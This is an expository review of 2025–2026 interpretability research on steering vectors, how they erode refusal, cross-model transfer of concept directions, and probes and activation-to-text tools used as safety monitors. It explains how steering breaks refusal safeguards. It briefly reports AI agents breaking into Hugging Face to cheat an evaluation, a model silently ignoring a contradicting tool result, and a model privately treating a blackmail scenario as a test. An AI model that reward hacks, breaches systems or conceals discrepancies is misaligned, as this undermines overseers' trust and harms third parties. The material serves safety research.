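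For the February 2026 revision of *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues chose weaker steering that preserves the model's general abilities. ICLR also lists the lower range in its abstract of the paper. The lower range is the better estimate of the risk in ordinary use, because few people would deploy a model that steering had visibly damaged. The older figures come from much stronger steering.

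Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features of a sparse autoencoder. These did about as much harm as random vectors or slightly more, and 817 of them could lead the model to comply with harmful requests. Many of the most effective features represented harmless concepts. When the researchers steered with the "brand identity" feature through a public steering service at its default settings, the model complied with harmful requests, in one case after first writing a refusal.

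Testing each feature on a few harmful requests and blocking those that make the model comply could still miss harmful features, because different features worked on different requests. Even the most harmful feature worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature's success in one category, such as fraud, was a poor predictor of its success in another.

### Overlap with refusal

Simple geometry may partly explain this effect for vectors that represent a concept. Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, the refusal direction is (0, 0, 1), and the difference in means for sycophancy is (3, 4, −1). Adding the sycophancy vector to make the model more agreeable also lowers the activation's component along the refusal direction by one. The two vectors are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of −1/√26 ≈ −0.20, but adding five times the sycophancy vector lowers that component by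 five.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested this on six Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They built difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and measured the attack success rate on the same 100 harmful requests. Steering raised the rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50. These large changes occurred when the requests also used one of two simple, widely known prompt templates that pressure a model to comply. Without a template, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 points. A developer who tests a steered model only on plain requests will therefore miss most of the danger.

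A vector's meaning poorly predicted its effect on how easy the models were to attack. Steering towards sycophancy made them easier to attack, as one might expect, but vectors for coordination with other AIs and for opposition to LGBTQ rights made them harder to attack.

A vector's overlap with the refusal direction was a much better predictor of its effect on the attack success rate. For each model, Li and colleagues plotted this effect against the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction, using the template with the clearest results. The cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B.

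The vector against LGBTQ rights points partly along the refusal direction, so adding it made Qwen models refuse many harmless requests as well as harmful ones. A lower attack success rate therefore does not always mean that a model is safer.

Overlap seems to be only part of the cause. Li and colleagues removed it from all their vectors, which in the example would turn (3, 4, −1) into (3, 4, 0). The average change in the attack success rate shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. For Qwen2.5-14B under one of the templates, it fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points.

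Li and colleagues offer two reasons why so much of the effect remains. A model may have several refusal directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, and a vector that opposes one may also oppose the others. Later layers can also turn a change that was initially perpendicular to the refusal direction into one that affects refusal. In either case, overlap with a single direction is more useful as a warning sign than as an explanation of the effect.

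Overlap with the refusal direction explains even less about random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful vectors and that direction, as one would expect of random directions in so many dimensions. This result and that of Li and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because some vectors push directly against refusal while others may disturb the computation that leads to it. Such disturbance would also account for some of the harm that remains after the overlap is removed.

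Xiong and colleagues propose another mechanism in *Steering Externalities* (2026). They built vectors from harmless data for ordinary purposes, such as making a model more compliant or getting it to answer in JSON, a structured data format. These vectors substantially raised the success of attacks by people who could only send text to the steered model. According to Xiong and colleagues, two things happen:

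- At the start of an answer, the vector takes probability away from the phrases that open a refusal.
- Inside the model, it moves the activations for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones, so the model has less room to tell them apart.

The JSON case illustrates the first effect. An answer in JSON usually begins with a bracket, while a refusal usually begins with words such as "I cannot". A vector that makes the bracket more likely therefore makes the refusal less likely, even though the vector has nothing to do with harm. This matters because safety training often works mainly through the first few tokens of an answer.

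### Repairing a vector

Xiong and colleagues recommend that, before release, developers attack their own models with steering switched on. This finds the problem but doesn't fix the vector, so developers still can't use it. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) try to repair the vector instead. Many vectors can produce the same behaviour, so they search among them for one that does less harm.

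The search uses two small sets of prompts, 32 harmless and 32 harmful. Let z be the activation at the last token of a prompt, in a layer after the push. Gradient descent looks for a new vector v that minimises

‖z with v − z with the old vector‖² on harmless prompts + λ ‖z with v − z without steering‖² on harmful prompts

The first term preserves the vector's intended effect. The second makes the model process harmful requests as it would without steering, and λ sets the weight of this term. After each step, the procedure rescales v to the old vector's length, so it can't succeed just by weakening the steering.

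One test used a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Many safety researchers want this trait, but adding the vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. Removing the vector's overlap with refusal did not fully reverse this increase on Qwen, and on Llama-3.1-8B it weakened the intended effect. The new vectors kept the intended effect and returned the attack success rate to about its level without steering.

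Aravindan and colleagues also tried the method on the opposite problem. A vector that adds refusal blocks more harmful requests but makes the model decline harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Model | Harmless requests answered in full | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| with refusal vector | 38.4% | 14.1% |
| with repaired vector | 61.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 25.3% |
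| with refusal vector | 39.0% | 15.3% |
| with repaired vector | 41.0% | 20.3% |

These results are weaker than they look. On Qwen, the repair removed the over-refusal but also removed almost three-quarters of the protection that the refusal vector had added. On Llama, it recovered a little under half of the lost answers and removed half of the protection. Adding the original refusal vector at half strength might have had the same effect, but Aravindan and colleagues do not report that comparison. Small differences also mean little, since the unsteered Qwen model's attack success rate was 28.7% in one experiment and 32.5% in the other.

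The repair must be repeated for every new vector, and there is no rule yet for choosing which layer's activations to compare. The repair can also fail when the intended effect and the side effect are hard to separate. For example, a vector that makes a model answer in French should also make it refuse in French. But on harmful prompts, the search copies the unsteered model, which refuses in English, so the repaired vector may pull the model back towards English.

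## Do different models share the same concepts?

A steering vector, and any repair to it, is made for one model. If models share concepts, a researcher could find a direction once and reuse it in other models. But "sharing a concept" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Both models have the concept | a probe or feature for it works in each model separately |
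| The models arrange their concepts alike | the same concepts lie close together in both, more often than chance would produce |
| A fitted map carries a direction from one model to the other | the carried direction works in the second model, and random directions carried by the same map don't |
| The same numbers work in both models | the direction works in the second model when someone copies it without a map |

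There is plenty of evidence that different models have the same concepts. Researchers have found directions for truth, sentiment and refusal in many models. The other three claims are harder to support.

### Two models with rotated spaces

Suppose model A has the formal and French directions from the earlier example, and model B computes exactly what A does, but with its activation space rotated by a quarter turn, so an activation (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B.

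| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction for "formal" | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Direction for "French" | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Activation for some text | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |

Both activations contain the same mixture of formal and French. But copying A's formal vector into B would make the text more French, because (0.6, 0.8) is B's direction for French. Nothing makes two separately trained models use the same axes, so a vector copied from one could represent any concept in the other.

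A researcher can recover the rotation by running the same texts through both models and saving a pair of activations for each text. With a₁, a₂ and so on for the activations in A and b₁, b₂ for those in B, least squares looks for the table of numbers T that minimises

‖Ta₁ − b₁‖² + ‖Ta₂ − b₂‖² + …

Suppose one text gives (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B, and another gives (1, 3) in A and (−3, 1) in B. The only table that fits both pairs exactly turns (x, y) into (−y, x). It turns A's formal direction, (0.6, 0.8), into (−0.8, 0.6), which is B's formal direction, although nobody labelled either text as formal or informal.

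Real models differ in width and never match this neatly, so researchers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large entries in T.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In their view, text and images are like those shadows because each gives only partial information about the same world.

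Their evidence was that similarity scores rise with scale. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), needs no map between the models. For each model, a researcher subtracts the average activation and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of texts. A rotation doesn't change these products. The two texts above have a dot product of 5 in both models, if we skip the subtraction. With K and L for the two tables,

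CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional and should be near 0 if they are unrelated. Another score measures what share of each text's k nearest neighbours the two models have in common.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores even when their activations are unrelated. Unrelated activations have a CKA above zero, and this error grows with the number of entries per activation relative to the number of texts. Depth also raises scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models offer 1,024 pairs of layers and two 80-layer models offer 6,400, so the deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

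To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts of one model so that the pairs no longer matched. They then repeated the procedure, including the search for the best layers, and counted only the similarity above what shuffled texts produced. After this correction, the rise in similarity with scale largely disappeared for CKA and similar scores but remained for nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

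But CKA differs from the neighbour score in two ways. It covers the whole space instead of small neighbourhoods, and it depends on exact numbers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a score that covers the whole space but ignores exact distances. The score takes the shortest set of links that connects all the items in each model, and counts the links that two models share. This agreement also rose with capability. It weakened as the lengths of the links had to match more closely, so the models seem to converge in large-scale structure but not in exact distances.

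These corrections mostly concern the comparison of language models with vision models. Two language models should be easier to match, since both learn from text.

### How language models arrange concepts

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models from six families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were base models, not trained as assistants. The researchers measured similarity with a version of CKA that corrects for small samples, and compared layers at the same relative depth instead of searching for the best match. For most pairs of models, CKA stayed above 0.7 at nearly every depth.

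They also tested whether context changes concepts in similar ways. For about 1,000 words, they compared each word's activation in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", with its activation in prompts about, for example, the word's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. The difference between the two activations is the word's displacement. No single direction explained more than 15% of the variation in these displacements, so a fixed steering vector can at best roughly approximate the effect of context.

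The researchers then set aside a fifth of the words and predicted their displacements in model B from relations in model A:

predicted displacement of w in B = Σ s(w, j) × (displacement of j in B) / Σ |s(w, j)|

Here j runs over the remaining words, and s(w, j) is the cosine between the displacements of w and j in model A. If "grief" and "sorrow" have similar displacements in A, the formula predicts that they will in B too. With Qwen2.5-7B as model A, the predictions for Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral3-8B and Gemma2-9B were clearly better than predictions with shuffled weights or random vectors. This supports the claim that models arrange concepts similarly, but it doesn't show that a vector can be transferred from one model to another, since the formula builds every prediction from B's own displacements.

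Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were more similar to the largest Qwen2.5 model (r = 0.78). The correlation between similarity and model size was much weaker (r = 0.31). This fits the platonic hypothesis, but Hu and colleagues note that more capable models may also have better training data. Some of the models were also smaller versions of that Qwen2.5 model.

Models with similar activations may still reason differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 16 models on 800 reasoning problems. Their activations were most alike on problems where reasoning failed, and the similarity collapsed once the models began writing their answers. According to the paper, hard problems spread a model's attention thinly over the text, which makes activations alike whatever the model has learned. A high CKA may therefore reflect how models take in text more than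 what they do with it.

### Carrying a steering vector across

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) took steering vectors for 11 concepts from one chat model and used them in another. Their main models were Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. For each concept, they used least squares to fit a map from one model to the other on the contrasting texts that defined the concept.

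The table shows how Llama 2 responded to vectors from Llama 3.1. Each figure is the probability that Llama 2 chose the answer matching the concept over one that didn't, so random guessing would give 50%.

| Vector added to Llama 2 | Coordination with other AIs | Corrigibility | Survival instinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2's own | 75% | 91% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1's, through the fitted map | 75% | 91% | 60% |
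| Llama 3.1's, copied without a map | 48% | 56% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1's, through a random map | 50% | 50% | 51% |

Copying the numbers failed, even though the same company made both models. The test wasn't possible with any other pair of the main models, because their activations differ in length.

The fitted map did as well as Llama 2's own vector, but simple algebra may explain this. A steering vector is the average difference in activations between the contrasting texts, and the researchers fitted the map on those same texts. If there are fewer texts than entries in an activation, least squares can usually match every pair of activations exactly. The map then turns the source model's steering vector into Llama 2's, even if the two models have nothing in common.

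Huang and colleagues also tried a map fitted on texts about a different concept, which avoids this problem. Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the test requests. Harmfulness vectors raised this to an average of 94% when transferred through the matching map and 51% through an unrelated one, where results for individual pairs of models ranged from 32% to 94%. So part of the transfer is real, but the matching maps make it look more complete than it is.

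A vector from a small model can also steer a larger one when it is mapped into the larger model's internal space. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such maps exist in general between models trained on the same data. Also in 2025, Narmeen Oozeer and colleagues transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors between models with up to 3 billion parameters, again training each map on data from the task itself.

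### What the map has to see

Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, found that a direction taken from one model can clearly change another model's behavior even when the effect isn't specific to that direction. He trained four small models on insecure code, after which they often put code into answers to unrelated questions. In 6 of the 12 model pairs, subtracting a direction carried over from the other model reduced the number of such answers by 13 to 46 out of 115. But random directions, or directions at right angles to the carried one, did about as much. The models' own directions outperformed such controls in three of the four cases.

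Pinto describes another weak result, from a 2026 study by Ayushi Agarwal with five models. Translated directions had the intended effect in 71.0% of cases, compared with 65.7% for the baseline.

A larger study in November 2026 offers an explanation for such failures. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They carried over a refusal direction for steering and a "correctness" direction for picking the right answer to a question. Their measure is the share of the target's own effect that the carried direction recovers:

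recovery = (effect of carried direction − no direction) / (effect of own direction − no direction)

A value of 100% means the carried direction works as well as the target model's own, and a negative value means it does worse than using no direction. TruthfulQA is a test built around common misconceptions, and ARC consists of science questions.

| Texts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correct answers, TruthfulQA | Correct answers, ARC |
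|---|---|---|---|
| mathematics problems only | 2% | 15% | −66% |
| ordinary questions from nine areas | 54% | 77% | 16% |
| the same, plus texts like the task's from other datasets | 88% | 82% | 73% |
| the same, plus texts from the task's own datasets | 102% | 98% | 88% |

Random directions passed through the map for ordinary questions recovered none of the refusal effect, so just disturbing the model does not explain the other figures.

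The two-dimensional example shows why the choice of texts matters. Suppose every text used to fit the map had an activation along A's first axis, such as (2, 0) or (3, 0). The fitted map would send this axis to B's second axis, and ridge regression would set the rest of the map to zero. The map would then send the formal vector (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.6), which is closer to B's French direction (37 degrees away) than to its formal one (53 degrees away).

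Armstrong and colleagues measure this with a coverage score c, the share of a direction's length that survives in the part of the space that the texts cover. Here c is 0.6. They prove that if the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own obeys

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

where κ is 1 for a rotation and can be larger for maps that stretch some directions more than others. In the example, √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, which allows exactly the 53 degrees we found. In the experiments, refusal directions with a coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. Poor coverage may also explain Syed's result, since his maps seem to rest on just 115 prompts.

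The 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence of shared structure than the 102% for refusal, because those questions had nothing to do with refusal. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts captures where the target model puts both groups, and the difference between those groups is the refusal direction. Armstrong and colleagues needed only 16 prompts of each kind to fit the map, but they could also use the same 32 prompts to build the direction in the target itself and recover 97%.

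The ARC result is harder to explain away because, without labels for the right answers, the researchers could not build a working direction in the target model from their 200 questions. The carried direction recovered 88%, so the map transferred something they could not readily find in the target's unlabelled activations.

Directions for detecting a concept may transfer between models more easily than directions for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B on neutral text. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive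 by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

A researcher also has to decide which layers to connect. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), no method of matching layers was best for all four target models. With one method, vectors from Llama-3.2-1B weakened refusal in two other Llama models, with attack success rates of 89% and 84%, but the same method reached only 20% and 29% in two Qwen models. Matching layers by relative depth did better on one of the Qwen models (52%) but almost completely failed on the Llama models.

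### Could a flexible map fit anything?

A map between two activations with 4,096 entries each has almost 17 million numbers to adjust. One way to limit this freedom is to allow only a rotation, which can't stretch or squeeze the space.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) carried vectors for single words between base models of different families. At a given layer, a word's vector is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to write that word, immediately or later. They fitted a rotation on the vectors for 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors for 300 other words. Then they compared how each carried vector and the target model's own vector for the same word changed the probabilities of about 2,500 further words. A vector for "dog", for example, should also make "puppy" more likely.

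Halfway through the models, a rotation matched the two sets of changes with a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.85 for the best unrestricted linear map and about zero for a rotation fitted on mismatched words. The rotation's correlation was 92% of the unrestricted map's, which is strong evidence that flexibility alone doesn't explain the transfer.

*Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) compared how vision models represent the same objects in images from two astronomical surveys. Only 2.2% of nearest neighbours matched before fitting a map between the representations and 4.2% matched afterwards, compared with 0.3% by chance. The match also improved more steeply with model size after fitting. A rotation would leave these neighbours unchanged, so the gain must come from other changes, mainly uneven stretching. In this case, the ease of mapping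 between models increased more clearly with size than their similarity did. Scores from fitted maps can therefore exaggerate convergence, although it is not clear how much this applies to language models.

### Common data, common teachers

Two language models might also match because they were trained on mostly the same web pages. Similarities within a model family are particularly weak evidence of general convergence. All the Pythia models, for instance, were trained on the same text in the same order.

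Simple word statistics don't seem to be enough to explain the match. Hu and colleagues found that language models matched each other much better than they matched word2vec and a similar method, which both learn from word co-occurrence. When Murphy and Brostow removed such statistics from their word vectors, CKA between model families fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

Part of the similarity doesn't depend on what the layers learned. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers with random ones and kept only the table that turns activations into word scores, CKA was still 0.57. The fair measure of the trained layers' contribution is the difference between 0.57 and 0.78.

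To rule out shared text as the explanation, they tested 19 image classifiers that had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, without any sentences. Word vectors from 23 language models, rotated into the classifiers, raised the right category's score on average in every pairing of language model and classifier. But the effect was only 23% as large as that of the classifier's own vectors, and two-thirds of it also went to closely related categories. The classifiers had still learned from human concepts, because people chose the 1,000 categories. Vision networks trained without labels showed no such match.

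Rare concepts seem to transfer less well between models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tests vectors that steer Gemma models between languages. The 2-billion-parameter model's own vectors succeeded in 31% of cases for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, while vectors transferred from the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 1% and 2%. More frequent languages transferred better, which suggests that two models' concepts match best when they are common in both models' training data.

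Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, could also make models alike. Google trained both of these Gemma models this way, and the three Ministral models in Hu and colleagues' study derive from one larger Mistral model. Distillation can't easily explain matches between families, such as Qwen and Llama, unless one was trained on text the other generated. In Armstrong and colleagues' experiments, refusal directions transferred as well between families as within them once the map had good coverage.

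### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can also learn a single dictionary of features for two models together, instead of transferring one direction at a time. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that does this, giving each feature one direction in each model. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn shared features rather than features that only one model has, so finding many shared features would be weak evidence that the models are alike.

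*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) corrects for this by reserving parts of the dictionary for features found in only one model. When it compared a Qwen model with a Llama model, it found a Qwen feature that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and a Llama feature that controlled agreement with narratives of American exceptionalism. The models could still share most of their concepts, but a monitor or steering tool built on the shared part would miss these features.

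### Do human languages share directions?

A single model represents all languages in the same space, so a direction can work in several languages without being mapped from one space to another. Beaglehole and colleagues' directions did this. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) reports that directions taken from other languages increased the use of the intended kind of figurative language in 23 of 24 averages over models and languages.

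Whether languages share a refusal direction depends on how well safety training has worked in each one. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports near-perfect transfer across many languages for directions taken from English and three other languages in which models reliably refuse harmful requests. But Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out that the only truly low-resource language in that study was Yoruba, where transfer was limited.

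Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Directions from languages with at least partial safety training worked broadly across languages. Directions from languages in which the model mostly fails to refuse did not work reliably in any language. This may be weak evidence about whether the languages share concepts, because if the model treats harmful and harmless requests alike in some language, the difference between them can't contain much refusal.

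*The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study of grammar in 17 languages. The more two languages differed in syntax, the worse a probe trained on one worked on the other (r = −0.66), as one would expect if related languages share more. But four of the 17 probes did no better than chance even in their own language, and probes were generally worse for languages unlike the rest. Steering also worked across languages, but its effect did not track how much their syntax differed.

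### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning starts from the weights of an existing model, so we would expect most directions to stay roughly the same. The same direction could then work in both models without a map between them. Syed describes a 2025 example in which Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned versions of a Qwen2.5 model in different ways that all produced misaligned behaviour. A direction from one version could remove that behaviour from the others.

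Armstrong and colleagues used fitted maps to test whether concept directions transfer between four base models and a set of chat models. When they included texts from the task in fitting the maps, the directions for correct answers on TruthfulQA and for sentiment recovered 93% to 101% of the target model's own performance, and the directions for ARC recovered 61% to 92%. The researchers did not test refusal, which chat models largely learn after base training.

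Fine-tuning can also create a new difference. In Syed's four models, one direction separated the activations before and after training on insecure code with 99.6% accuracy. When he trained one of them on secure code with the same settings, the accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

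## Can the same directions make a model safer?

To make a model safer, a developer can read a concept direction to detect when the model is making something up or breaking a rule, or steer along the direction to prevent that behavior. Reading has mostly worked better so far.

### Probes as detectors

Beaglehole and colleagues tested their directions on hallucination benchmarks, including HaluEval and FAVA. They trained a predictor at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and took a direction from each. They then projected the activations onto these directions and trained one more predictor on the projections from all layers. For comparison, they asked GPT-4o and Llama itself to judge the same texts. The figures are accuracy in percent.

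| Detector | HaluEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
| RFM on the activations | 93.8 | 68.4 |
| Logistic regression on the activations | 93.5 | 61.4 |
| Linear regression on the activations | 92.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 60.0 | 54.3 |

The accuracy on HaluEval came mainly from Llama's activations, and RFM added little, since plain linear and logistic probes scored within a point of it. Llama's own verdicts were right only 60% of the time, while probes on its activations were right more than 90% of the time, so the activations contain information that the model doesn't use when asked for a verdict.

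The comparison also gives the probes an advantage, because they learned from about 12,000 labelled HaluEval examples while the judges got none. The probes may partly have learned what false answers look like in this benchmark. The researchers also applied directions learned from question answering to a more general set of HaluEval texts. The best detector scored 84.6% on these texts, but a method that flagged almost nothing scored 67.3%, since most of them contain no hallucination.

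On FAVA, the gap between RFM and GPT-4o is smaller than the margins of error, which are 4.0 and 3.1 points. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably be a better judge. Even GPT-4o beat the detectors built on Llama-3.1-8B on TruthGen, a test of truthfulness, though a detector built on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B beat GPT-4o. The lasting advantage of probes is that they need very little extra computation, because they only project activations the model computes anyway, while a judge has to process the whole text again.

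A detector with high accuracy on a benchmark can still raise many false alarms in use. Suppose it correctly classifies 93.8% of answers with hallucinations and 93.8% of answers without them, and 1% of a model's answers contain a hallucination. Out of 10,000 answers, it catches about 94 of the 100 with hallucinations but also flags about 614 of the 9,900 without them, so only about 13% of its warnings are correct.

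Another reason for developers to look inside their models is that the text may not show what they need to know. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A judge that reads only text will miss more as models do more of their work internally.

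One behaviour developers want to catch this way is reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an extreme example from July, when hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes that detect it in real time.

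### Neurons as ready-made detectors

A probe needs labelled examples of the behaviour, which a developer may not have. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether the neurons in a model's MLP layers could do the same job without training. Each neuron adds a fixed vector w to the residual stream, multiplied by a number a that depends on the text, so a might work as a detector and w as a steering vector.

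Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most and what that neuron contributes to the output.

In open-weight models, these neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods.

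This seems to conflict with the older finding that most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap argue that researchers should look at what a neuron writes, not only at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the Gospels. It adds "John" both times, because the tool is called John the Ripper and John is the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

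The example may also explain why neurons compare better with trained methods at steering than at detection. This neuron's number a is negative in both contexts, so the neuron adds a vector along −w, and steering along −w should predictably make "John" more likely. But the neuron's activity would be a poor sign that a text is about password cracking, since it is also active for the Gospels.

### Turning activations into text

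Probes and neurons can only find what someone has thought to look for. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, describe an activation in ordinary sentences, so a researcher can read what is there without choosing a concept first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them for several Claude models. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

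- The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it.
- The reconstructor, which has only the lower layers of the model, reads the description and produces an activation ĥ.

Training reduces the error ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers measure success as

1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

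This score is 0 if the descriptions contain no useful information and 1 if the reconstructor recovers every activation exactly. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore start by training both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the surrounding text, which raises the score to about 0.3 to 0.4. They then train the verbalizer further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for descriptions from which the reconstructor can recover the activation.

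Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. The team therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer, and found them.

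In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result, and tracing the influence of autoencoder features confirmed the early computation. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

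NLAs can also show that a model treats a situation as a test even when the model doesn't say so. In one Anthropic safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". When a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. NLAs flagged only two of 50 transcripts of real coding work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

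A description can be turned into a steering vector as well. The researchers edit the text, run both versions through the reconstructor, and subtract:

v = ĥ(edited description) − ĥ(original description)

Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, editing related words, and steering the model with the resulting vector changed the rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something the model uses.

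The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check these claims only because they have the text, so they can't check a claim about what the model "suspects" in the same way. Training also rewards a description for allowing reconstruction, whether or not it is true.

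NLAs are therefore most useful for suggesting explanations that someone then tests by other means. When researchers deliberately misaligned a model as a test, AI agents with NLAs found the root cause more often than agents with other tools. Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

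### Steering away from several harms at once

A developer could steer the model towards safe answers instead of waiting for a monitor to raise an alarm. A single safety direction may not be enough, since one request can ask for help with both a privacy violation and a financial fraud. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAM-Steer, a method that uses a separate direction for each of seven categories of harm and sets how much of each to apply based on the activation.

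For each category, they average the activations of safe and unsafe examples and scale both averages to length 1, which gives the vectors s and u. For a new request with activation z, also scaled to length 1, the method computes

m = z · u − z · s

w = (m − a) / (b − a), limited to the range 0 to 1

The number m is large if the request looks more like the unsafe examples than the safe ones. The limits a and b come from other safe and unsafe examples, so that the risk score w is 0 for nearly all safe requests.

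The method then combines the safety directions in proportion to their risk scores and rotates the activation towards the result without changing its length. With φ as the largest rotation allowed for each category, the angle is

θ = (largest w) × (w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Suppose a request scores 0.8 for privacy, 0.4 for fraud, and 0 for every other category, and the limits are 30 degrees for privacy and 15 degrees for fraud. The average of the limits, weighted by the scores, is (24 + 6) / 1.2 = 25 degrees, and multiplying by 0.8 gives a rotation of 20 degrees. A request that scores 0 in every category gets no steering. The rotation applies only to the last token of the prompt, at one layer, and the model then writes its answer normally.

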